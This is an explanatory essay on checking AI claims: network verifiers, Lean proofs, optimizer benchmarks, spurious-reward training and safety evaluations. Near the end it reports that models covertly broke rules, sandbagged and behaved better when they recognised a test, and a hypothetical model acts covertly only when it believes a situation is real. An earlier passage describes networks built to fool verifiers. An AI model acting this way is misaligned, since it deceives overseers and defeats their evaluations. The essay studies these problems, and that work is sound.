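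If x instead ranges from 0.6 to 1.4, the first term lies between 0.6 and 1.4 and the second between 0.1 and 0.9. The bounds on f are then −0.3 and 1.3, and the proof fails, even though f is exactly 0.5 for every x in this range. The bounds are loose because the lower one combines the smallest value of the first term with the largest value of the second, which would require x to be 0.6 and 1.4 at the same time. A failed proof is therefore no evidence that a network misbehaves, and only a counterexample would be, meaning an input that breaks the property.

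One remedy is to split the range. The bounds are 0.1 and 0.9 on both halves, 0.6 to 1.0 and 1.0 to 1.4, so the proof that failed on the whole range succeeds on each half. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, and doing the same for 3,072 inputs gives 2³⁰⁷².

Another remedy is to keep track of how each term depends on x. When x is above 0.5, each ReLU outputs its input, so f is x − (x − 0.5), and x cancels out. If a ReLU could be on or off, the verifier encloses it between straight lines. For x from 0.2 to 1.0, the input to the second ReLU runs from −0.3 to 0.5, and the ReLU never rises above the line 0.625(x − 0.2). So f is at least x − 0.625(x − 0.2) = 0.375x + 0.125, which is smallest at x = 0.2, where it equals 0.2. In this case that is the true minimum of f, whereas interval bounds give −0.3.

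### From 13,000 parameters to 138 million

Modern histories of such proofs usually start with *Reluplex* (2017), which presented a solver for ReLU networks. Its main test was ACAS Xu, a prototype system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of the aircraft. These networks were about ten times larger than the largest that earlier methods could handle. If every neuron can be on or off, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. The solver avoids most of them by computing bounds that determine whether a neuron is on. Even so, the original proofs took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

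Researchers have held a verification competition every year since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest one, in which 13 tools attempted up to 3,618 problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors. These are some of the networks:

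| Benchmark | Task | Parameters | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advising aircraft | 13,000 | 5 |
| ViT | Classifying images with a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 |
| CIFAR-100 | Classifying images | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 |
| cGAN | Generating and checking road images | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 |
| VGGNet16 | Classifying images | 138 million | 150,528 |

Parameter counts overstate the progress. The largest network has about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network, but a benchmark can be in the competition without the tools being able to solve it, and parameters are only one source of difficulty. The largest cGAN network has 68 million parameters but only five inputs, so a verifier can split the input ranges. There are only 18 VGGNet16 problems, and they range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values.

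Of the networks in the competition, the two vision transformers are the most similar to language models, which are also transformers. The designers of the vision transformers made verification possible by cutting them to two or three layers and replacing one standard component. They correctly classify about 60 percent of test images in a task with ten classes. The largest language models with public weights have around a trillion parameters, more than ten million times as many as either vision transformer.

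Certificates also take a lot of computation for networks trained to make them easy. One benchmark tested 10,000 images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. One network classified 83.5 percent of the images correctly, and at a distance of 2 brightness levels, α,β-CROWN certified 66.0 percent as both correct and stable. It ran out of time on another 6.6 percent. For a wider version of the network, it certified 60.3 percent and ran out of time on 14.3 percent. The true share of correct and stable images is therefore between 66.0 and 72.6 percent for the first network and between 60.3 and 74.6 percent for the second, so the test doesn't establish which is more robust. At a distance of 8 levels, the best certified accuracy was only 35.5 percent.

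### What counts as nearby

The property a user cares about is rarely robustness to brightness changes of up to 2 levels. When a robot's camera moves, for example, every pixel changes. The competition's MetaRoom benchmark covers camera movement by calculating how far each pixel's value can shift, but the movements are tiny, typically 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees.

Text is harder still, because a word can't be changed by a small amount such as 0.01. The safeNLP benchmark shows one way around this. It includes a filter meant to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and another for medical questions. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden neurons classifies the list. For each sentence, the benchmark's designers generated rewordings, converted them to numbers, and took the smallest box containing them all.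 The verifier must prove that the small network gives the right answer everywhere in this box.

Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but a rewording that the designers didn't generate can fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produces the numbers, although that model does most of the computation.

### Certificates that are wrong

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. Vibecheck, the tool that came second in the 2026 competition, was written largely by Claude Code over two months. The competition rules discourage false certificates by awarding 10 points for a correct answer and deducting 150 for an incorrect one, so guessing raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are correct.

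The organizers can deduct points for a false certificate only if they know it is false, and for most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance. When tools disagree, the organizers check whether the tool that reported a violation has a valid counterexample. If a property is false but no tool finds a counterexample, a false certificate earns the same 10 points as a true one. Some benchmarks make such undetected errors more likely. The transformer benchmark excludes most images for which a standard attack found a counterexample, and its designers acknowledge that the remaining problems may not reveal unsound verifiers.

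*SoundnessBench* (2024) addresses this with networks trained to contain counterexamples that the usual attacks miss. A verifier that certifies one of these networks must be wrong, and this test revealed bugs in leading verifiers. The competition adopted the idea, and according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), every SoundnessBench problem that year had a counterexample. The 2026 edition used 60 SoundnessBench problems on two networks, along with 100 problems from another benchmark that encodes logic puzzles with known answers, half of which are solvable.

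Removing bugs would still leave a gap between the proof and the network that people run. Proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, while computers round. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Consider the sum

16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216.

A computer that adds from left to right gets 0, while one that subtracts the large numbers first gets 1, without any rounding. Someone could build this sum into a network as a switch, so that the network behaves well when the result is 1 and badly when it is 0. A verifier that subtracts the large numbers first can track its own rounding errors and still conclude that the result is always 1. The deployed network might add from left to right, in which case the certificate would hold for the network in exact arithmetic but not for the network as deployed.

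Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited this weakness by building networks that detect features of the computer they run on, such as the order and precision of its operations, and change their behaviour in response. With these networks, they could mislead every verifier they tested. They also proved that bounding a network's exact output doesn't in general bound its rounded output, even for interval methods that handle their own rounding correctly, and argued that guaranteeing bounds on the rounded output takes much more computation.

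Rounding errors are mainly a problem when someone wants to deceive the verifier. In an ordinary network they are usually small, and a certificate with a wide margin will probably still hold. Close calls cause problems even in the competition. Suppose a network's output should stay above zero, and its true minimum is 0.00005. The property holds, but until 2026 the organizers allowed a small tolerance when they checked counterexamples, so they could have accepted both a proof of the property and a "violation" with an output of 0.00005. Ladner and colleagues now put violations that depend on a tolerance of 0.0001 in a separate category. A tool still gets full points for finding such a violation, but the violation no longer counts against a tool that proved the opposite.

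### A model of the world, a specification and a proof

Guarantees about nearby images cover little of what most people mean by safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposed extending proofs to an AI system's effects on the world. Its premise is that AI systems may soon be at least as dangerous as power stations and other critical systems, which must already meet strict safety standards. It therefore argues that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their system is safe, with evidence strong enough to justify high confidence.

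The proposed guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world the model describes.

Several benchmarks in the 2026 competition work this way on a small scale. One contains nine control tasks, each described by two to six numbers. A network marks some states as safe, and the verifier must prove that no marked state breaks the safety rule and that the controlled system never leaves the marked set. The proof must cover every state within wide limits, not just those near an example. The networks have 1,000 to 4,000 parameters.

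Another benchmark concerns the stability of a small drone. Its world model is a neural network trained to imitate the drone's equations of motion. This makes the proof easier because the whole problem then consists of ReLUs, but the proof applies only to this model. If the model is slightly off, the result may not hold for the equations, which also leave out things such as a damaged rotor.

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody has a complete mathematical description of a drone's surroundings, let alone of a society in which millions of people use an AI system. Harm is also hard to define. A rule that an aircraft must stay within three metres of the centre line is easy to write as a formula, but a rule that medical advice must not hurt anyone would need a model of the patient, the illness and what the patient will do with the advice.

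A defender can reply that engineers never have complete models and still build safe bridges by allowing for more wind and weight than they expect. A world model can similarly allow a range of behaviours instead of predicting one, but wider ranges make proofs harder, as they did for the two-neuron network.

The guarantee can also be a probability, which helps with random events such as gusts of wind but less with mistakes in the model. Suppose a verifier proves that the chance of an accident is below one in a million, but there is a 1 percent chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters. The proof then supports a bound of only about 1 percent on the overall chance of an accident.

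Another reply is that a specification needn't define harm in general. A proof that a power line stays below its limit or a drone stays upright is valuable, and people can inspect its assumptions, whereas they can't inspect a neural network's learned tendencies. This reply seems right for systems with a narrow job, but it does little for general-purpose assistants, which are the systems most likely to pass the capability thresholds at which the proposal would require a guarantee.

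By 2026 the three components had advanced very unevenly. AI systems had become good at writing proofs, but this helps most where the world model and the specification are already exact, as in mathematics and some software.

### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. Its kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the axioms. People and AI systems usually write proofs with the help of programs called tactics, which fill in steps automatically. A faulty tactic can't get a false theorem accepted because, as Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains, the kernel checks the finished proof. Other programs can recheck it later.

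Verification guarantees that the formal statement follows from the axioms, provided that the kernel is sound. Someone could still cheat by adding the desired theorem as an axiom, so *Checking large AI generated projects* (Rute, 2025) lists a check, which Lean can perform itself, that a proof uses only the three standard axioms.

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof, written with AI assistance, which Lean's kernel accepted even though it was invalid. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel dropped part of a certain kind of definition without checking it, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. Any statement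 can be proved from a contradiction, including that the Collatz conjecture is false. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after someone reported the bug.

The false disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, cited this as a reason to doubt the value of such checkers, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. De Moura replied that the disproof needed two unrelated bugs, one in each program, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs. The disproof passed only a week-old version of nanoda, and an up-to-date copy would have rejected it.

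Lean's developers have since used proofs to make the checkers themselves more reliable. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under close human supervision. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche that would let it accept a contradiction, assuming the set theory behind the proof is consistent. A compiler bug could still make the compiled checker behave incorrectly, so the developers made a second version in another language and proved it follows the same algorithm.

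Breitner (2026) recounts in *Riemann con leche* that mathematicians used this checker in November to examine an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

A proof in Lean is about as strong as a guarantee gets. It is much stronger than a certificate for a neural network because it doesn't depend on how a computer rounds numbers or on a model of the physical world. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means.

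### 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 mathematics problems, including the ones on Fourier transforms and matrix multiplication that overturned decades of expectations. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

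OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction the other two depended on. None of the three came with Lean code. OpenAI had warned in the notes to the release that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow, *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

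The model had tried about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), so it produced results for roughly one in eleven. The 3,600 failures on other problems don't weaken a valid proof the way many tries weaken a benchmark score picked from among them. But the failures matter for proofs that no computer has checked. If the model had written a convincing but false proof for even 1 percent of the problems it failed to solve, about 36 of the results would be wrong.

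About 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code. Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), by a mathematician who promotes the use of Lean, explains how much that code establishes. Of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the manuscript's main theorem. One manuscript proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, a lesser result. OpenAI published whatever code it had and never claimed that the code always covered the main theorem, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" could easily assume that it did.

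A formal statement can also look right but misstate the theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is a whole number of at least 3. The Xena Project gives a two-line version in Lean that most readers would accept. It lets a, b and c be any natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and no sound kernel will accept a proof of it. But Lean would accept a proof of its negation, and someone who mistook the statement for Fermat's Last Theorem could then announce that a computer had disproved the theorem.

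An expert can spot this mistake at a glance because the statement is short. Other statements depend on long chains of definitions. In one proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, the statement alone requires more than 10,000 lines of new code. The company Axiom used AI to prove the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what its formal theorem means, and the Xena Project's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exceptional groups. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. If the definition of a group on the list were wrong, the real group would probably be missing, so the theorem would be false and could not be proved. A successful proof might not reveal an error that made the list too long.

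In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), seven Lean experts, including Avigad and Buzzard, warn that a rushed effort to translate all of mathematics into Lean would be more likely to do lasting damage than good.

 A wrong definition in a shared library would affect every theorem that uses it, and each of those theorems would still pass the kernel.

Size also makes it hard to repeat the check. When Anthropic asked the Xena Project's author to examine the company's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own computer ran out of memory on the 13 million lines of code. The author declined to vouch for the proof until the code compiled on a machine lent by Anthropic, which had 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

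The author stresses that nobody has yet applied these tests systematically to OpenAI's release, and sees no reason to expect failures. A small website, Artificial Wasteland, did apply them to its own pages. Its report *The Footprint Moved* covers 26 Lean files behind results that the site called machine-checked. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site claimed more than the files proved.

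## 2021 to 2026: training methods compared under equal tuning

Nobody can prove that one way of training a language model is better than another, so there is no proof for Lean to check. Researchers have to train models both ways and compare them, and the result depends on how well they ran each method.

Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps to reduce its loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. A training speedup is the amount of data or compute the old method needs to reach a given loss, divided by the amount the new method needs to reach the same loss. If the old method takes 28 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and the new one takes 20 billion, the speedup is 1.4×. A 2× speedup saves 50 percent of the data or compute, a 1.4× speedup saves about 29 percent, and a 1.1× speedup saves about 9 percent.

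An exponential speedup can survive a poorly tuned baseline, but a speedup of 1.4× may not.

### Claims of twice the speed

An optimizer is the rule for changing each parameter at each step. The standard one for language models has been AdamW, which adjusts the step for each parameter according to how large its recent slopes have been. In 2023, *Sophia* claimed a 2× speedup over Adam, the method AdamW is based on. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* introduced an optimizer called Lion and reported that it cut the compute for training image generators by a factor of up to 2.3. For language models, the paper claimed only similar or better performance.

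*No Train No Gain* (2023) tested both optimizers on two older kinds of language model with a fixed compute budget. The optimizers' gains vanished when the baseline's learning rate had fully decayed. The learning rate sets the size of each training step, and researchers usually lower it towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. A baseline stopped before this decay is complete looks worse than it is.

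Papers on other optimizers continued to claim 2× speedups. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The training data ranged from one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount, a common guideline of about 20 tokens per parameter.

Their tuning had three phases.

1. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, tried a range of values, and kept a new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They repeated this until nothing helped, in six combinations of model size and data.
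2. They identified the settings whose best values changed with scale and tuned only those in six more combinations.
3. They fitted formulas to the best values and used them to choose settings for the 1.2-billion-parameter models. A full search for AdamW at that size improved on the formula's choice by no more than 0.003.

To turn losses into speedups, they fitted a curve to AdamW's results at each model size,

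loss = αD^(−B) + β,

where D is the number of training tokens and the other letters are fitted constants. They then looked up how much data AdamW would need to match a rival's loss.

The best rivals peaked at 1.4× on the smallest models, then fell to about 1.3× on the middle sizes and only about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. The largest models trained with the rivals also did no better on standard benchmarks, where AdamW averaged 67.2 percent and Muon, one of the best rivals, averaged 67.0.

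### How a weak baseline inflates a gain

Several earlier papers had taken AdamW's settings from the recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that raising the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW nearly twice as fast at training a model of 100 million parameters. A new optimizer with no real advantage could therefore show a 2× speedup if its inventors tuned it but not AdamW, and a real speedup of 1.1× would appear to be 2.2×.

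Small changes in loss are enough to cause this. In one example, doubling the warm-up period, during which the learning rate rises, and halving the amount of data per step lowered AdamW's loss from 3.298 to 3.263. If doubling the training data lowers the loss by 0.1, this improvement of 0.035 is worth about 27 percent more data, which is more than the best rival optimizers gained at 1.2 billion parameters.

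Giving two optimizers identical settings can still favor one of them, because their best settings differ. Weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step, worked best at about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Loss curves can also cross as the learning rate falls, so Wen and colleagues recommend comparing optimizers only at the end of training.

Sophia's inventors did tune the learning rate of their baseline, AdamW. But according to Wen and colleagues, the inventors' code didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than with proper shuffling. With shuffled data, Sophia offered no significant speedup on models under 500 million parameters.

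Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, measured how much of one claimed gain came from tuning. The method under test weakens weight decay as the learning rate falls. Its speedup over the baseline was 1.52× when both used the same settings and 1.03× after Xin tuned both, so the saving fell from 34 percent of a run to 3 percent.

The shared settings had too much weight decay for both methods. Over a whole run, the new method applies about 27 percent less decay than the ordinary one, so it corrected part of the excess, and tuning the ordinary method corrected the rest.

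The remaining advantage was small but appeared in all four repeated comparisons. It also grew with model size, from about 10 to 21 percent of the untuned advantage. That trend rests on three sizes, and Xin trained the two larger ones only once per setting. The largest used only 15 million parameters per token.

### Muon in large models

Muon is the main reason not to dismiss new optimizers altogether. A layer's parameters form a matrix, and so does each update an optimizer makes to them. Muon sets all the singular values of this update to about 1. For example, if the proposed update has rows (5, 1) and (1, 5), its singular values are 6 and 4, and Muon replaces it with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose singular values are both 1. This stops a few strong patterns from dominating what the layer learns.

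In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025), Liu, Su and colleagues, mostly from Moonshot AI, reported that Muon needed about 52 percent of AdamW's compute, a speedup of 1.9×. They had found that Muon's advantage shrank as models and datasets grew, and restored it by adding weight decay and rescaling the updates to about the size of AdamW's. Wen and colleagues point out that these comparisons used only the Chinchilla amount of data. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) reported that Muon needed 10 to 15 percent fewer tokens, a speedup of 1.11× to 1.18×, much closer to Wen and colleagues' figure.

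Large laboratories adopted Muon anyway. Moonshot used a variant for Kimi K2, and Zhipu AI trained the 744-billion-parameter GLM-5 with Muon, according to the PyTorch website. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using Muon for most parts of the model because the model learns faster and more stably with it. Microsoft used it for the 2.8-trillion-parameter MAI-Base-2.

Adoption shows that these companies consider Muon worth using, but not that it halves the cost of training. A 9 percent saving is worth having on an expensive run. Muon also needs less memory than AdamW because it stores one running average per parameter instead of two.

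Muon may also work better with large batches. A batch is the data a model processes before each update, and larger batches let a company spread the work over more processors. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters at NVIDIA. They found that AdamW deteriorated as the batches grew, while Muon stayed stable at up to 100 million tokens per batch.

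Wen and colleagues fitted a trend to their runs and predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with the Chinchilla amount of data. Khona and colleagues found that Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW on a 30-billion-parameter model with equal batches. Muon scored 82.5 percent on mathematics against AdamW's 79.7, and the two were almost tied on coding. These results count against extending Wen and colleagues' trend to the models companies train, though the two studies used different designs and amounts of data.

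The NVIDIA comparison wasn't fully tuned either. Khona and colleagues set Muon's learning rate by matching the size of its updates to AdamW's, and used the same weight decay for both. At the standard batch size, this probably favours AdamW, because the settings came from an existing AdamW recipe. In the comparison on the 72-billion-parameter model, the Muon run used twice the batch size and started with small batches that grew, while the AdamW run kept its batch size fixed. Muon scored 4.5 points higher on coding and 3.3 points lower on mathematics, but it isn't clear how much of either difference comes from the optimizer.

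In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), including some of the earlier paper's team, propose a remedy for Muon's shrinking advantage. They replace weight decay with a rule that keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant. At 1.2 billion parameters, they report a speedup over AdamW of 1.2× to 1.3×, compared with about 1.1× for ordinary Muon. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to a lower loss than AdamW's, but chose the settings for both runs by hand. A replication would be especially useful because this time the team was testing its own method.

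### Data, time and what happens afterwards

Using less data saves time only if each step takes about as long as before. Muon's extra matrix calculations make each step slower. If Muon needs 1.4 times less data but processes data at half the speed, the speedup in time is 1.4 × 0.5 = 0.7, so the run takes longer.

*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW and Muon on two small language models and two small image classifiers, with 23 candidate settings for each optimizer. With equal data, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs. With equal training time, Muon still won on images, but AdamW won on language by 3 to 7 percent in average loss over the run. Muon's computations took 56 to 70 percent of the training time, compared with 6 to 9 percent for AdamW's.

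Akhtar and colleagues used Muon's reference code on a single processor, and their largest model had 34 million parameters. Wen and colleagues cite evidence that efficient code can keep Muon's extra computation below 10 percent. However, *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found a similar problem in image and video models of 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon learned more per step at every size, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses sooner.

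Lack of tuning also hurt Muon more than AdamW. When Akhtar and colleagues picked one of the 23 settings at random, Muon's average loss over the run was 13.7 percent worse than with its best setting, and AdamW's was 7.5 percent worse than with its own. When they used the best of ten random settings, both figures fell below 1 percent.

Even an optimizer that reaches a lower loss in training may lose its advantage once the model is fine-tuned on a specific task. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) reports that, with enough training data, models trained with AdamW do better after fine-tuning than models trained with Muon, although the Muon models had the lower loss beforehand.

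### A test with 30 questions

Researchers who train models to reason often measure progress with mathematics competitions. The AIME 2024 test has 30 questions. If a model has a 50 percent chance of answering each one correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.09,

or about 9 percentage points. If two models each have an independent error of this size, the standard error of the difference between them is about 13 points. A gain of 10 points could easily be luck.

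Part of this error comes from which questions are on the test, and part comes from randomness in the model's answers. Repeating the test reduces only the second part. Using the same questions for both models also makes the comparison more precise, because a hard set lowers both scores. But reducing the standard error to 1 point would take about 2,500 questions.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models 20 times each, changing only the seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. They report a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points between runs. With 30 independently answered questions, the standard deviation can't exceed about 9 points, so the larger figures probably describe the gap between the best and worst runs. Either way, one run is too few, and they recommend at least ten.

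Running the same model on different computers also changed its AIME score by up to 8 points, and changing how randomly it sampled words changed scores by up to 15 points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published methods under the same conditions. Many used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and training makes high-reward answers more likely. Reinforcement learning brought little or no statistically significant gain to small models that had already learned to reason by imitating a larger one. It improved Qwen2.5-Math base models, but they often still scored below versions trained on worked examples. Gains also shrank on the newer AIME 2025, which suggests some methods had been fitted too closely to the older test.

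Weak baselines were a problem here too. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement learning papers with scores published elsewhere for the same models, and concluded that the papers had underestimated the models' starting performance. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat the original model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which requires no training.

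### Rewards from coin flips

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems using rewards that had nothing to do with whether its answers were right, then measured its gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 questions. This control resembles the random labels that interpretability researchers use to test probes.

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| For correct answers | 29.1 |
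| For incorrect answers | 24.6 |
| At random | 21.4 |
| For correct formatting | 16.4 |

With 500 questions, the standard error is at most about 2 points, so luck on the test can't explain these gains. Correct rewards added only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. Rewards that worked on Qwen models often failed on Llama 3 and OLMo 2, two other model families.

It is surprising that random rewards have any effect. The training method, GRPO, has the model write several answers to each problem, then makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the rest less likely. When the rewards are random, a good answer is as likely to lose probability as to gain it, so the changes should cancel out on average.

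Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one round of training can change the probability of a word. If the limit is 20 percent, a word with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before the limit applies, while a word with a probability of 0.9 can rise freely because its limit would be 1.08, and no probability can exceed 1. Random rewards can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

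Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing code, and it gets better results when it does, even though it can't run the code. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, by one of the paper's coauthors, reports that spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from about 65 percent to over 90 percent. A model without such a useful habit has less to gain from spurious rewards.

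Another explanation is that Qwen had been trained on the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, describes an experiment in which researchers gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6 percent of the problems word for word, while Llama 3.1-8B completed 3.8 percent. On new problems that couldn't have been in Qwen's training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the random rewards switch Qwen from reasoning to recalling stored answers.

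Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that memorized tests can't be the whole explanation, because spurious rewards can also help where there is no contamination. They say clipping makes the model more confident in its outputs, but greater confidence isn't enough to improve its answers. They also warn that the prompt's format can substantially change Qwen-Math's starting score. Some of a measured gain may therefore come from learning the expected format.

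*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained versions of OLMo 2 with random rewards. Two versions responded differently to identical answers and rewards. Training on meaningless strings of tokens also had very different results depending on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

*Checking the Checkers* describes the cause as unsettled, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping rules. The explanations could also all be partly right. Even so, a gain with Qwen2.5-Math on an old test is weak evidence for any new reward, and researchers can check the gain by also testing a random reward and a second model family.

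### A small model's hidden source of success

An ablation can show that a method works for a different reason than its inventors thought. In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a brain-inspired network. They reported that with only 27 million parameters it solved 41 percent of ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require working out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. Posts about the model on X got over 4 million views, according to ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*.

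ARC Prize, the organization behind the puzzles, tested the model on hidden tasks. *ARC Prize Team's HRM Analysis* reports that the model solved 32 percent of these and 2 percent of the tasks in the harder ARC-AGI-2. The first score was impressive for such a small model, but an ordinary transformer of similar size did almost as well when it replaced the hierarchical design. Most of the performance came from an outer loop in which the model repeatedly refines its answer.

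The loop was also useful in the Tiny Recursive Model, which builds on the earlier work and has only 7 million parameters. ARC Prize reports that the model reached 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2.

*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) examined this successor and found that voting over 1,000 attempts on altered versions of each puzzle added 10.75 points to its score. The model also receives an identification code for each puzzle, and its accuracy fell to zero when the researchers replaced the code with a blank or random one. The network therefore depends on what it has learned about each puzzle and can't simply apply a general reasoning skill to a new one.

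### Safety scores that rise with capability

Researchers need a safety score to evaluate safety training, but the score may measure something other than safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of models and found that many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with both capability and training compute.

Suppose a truthfulness test consists of questions that people often get wrong. A larger model knows more facts and scores higher, even if it is no more honest about what it knows. If the correlation between the test and general capability is 0.9, capability statistically accounts for 81 percent of the variation in scores between models. A company could then present an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing".

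A model that makes fewer factual mistakes is safer in some ways, as a defender of such tests could point out, but ordinary AI development would produce those improvements anyway. *Safetywashing* proposes that safety research pursue goals that can be separated from general capability. For a new training method, this means comparing models of equal capability, or checking whether the safety score improves more than the gain in capability would predict.

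Correlations between models matter less when researchers test the same model before and after safety training. But training can also change how the model responds to the test itself.

### Models that recognize a test

In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI systems for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). The researchers taught two OpenAI models to reason, before acting, about a set of written principles against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed greatly from the training tasks.

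The rate of covert actions fell about 30-fold for both models, from 13 percent to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 percent to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. The test tasks differed enough from the training tasks that the models are unlikely to have just memorized the right responses.

However, the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. If a model behaves well only when it notices a test, better behaviour in tests is weak evidence of how it behaves in use. In an extreme hypothetical case, a model acts covertly in 20 percent of the situations it believes are real and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 35 percent of tests, its measured rate of covert action is 0.65 × 20 = 13 percent. Training that did nothing except raise recognition to 98 percent would reduce the measured rate to 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 percent without changing the model's behaviour in real use.

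Schoen and colleagues looked for this effect by changing the statements about being tested in the models' reasoning. Covert actions became less common with awareness of a test and more common without it. They couldn't rule out that awareness caused at least part of the improvement. The hypothetical case shows only that the headline rates alone can't distinguish a change in behaviour from a change in how often models recognise a test.

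The experiment also depended on reasoning that people could read. A model could recognize a test without saying so in its reasoning, and then searching or editing that reasoning would not reveal the effect. Schoen and colleagues warn that this kind of check will become less reliable as models' reasoning departs from ordinary English. They also did not test the training on a model that was already deceiving its developers to protect its own goals, the case where good behaviour in tests would be least informative.

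## How claims were checked in practice

The hardest questioning of Tang's algorithm took place during lectures that lasted about an afternoon in total. Researchers using classical computers took a year to answer a claim by the quantum computing company D-Wave, and a few weeks to answer one by IBM. Some claims about AI safety methods have had no comparable test because only the developer can run one.

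### Four hours at Berkeley

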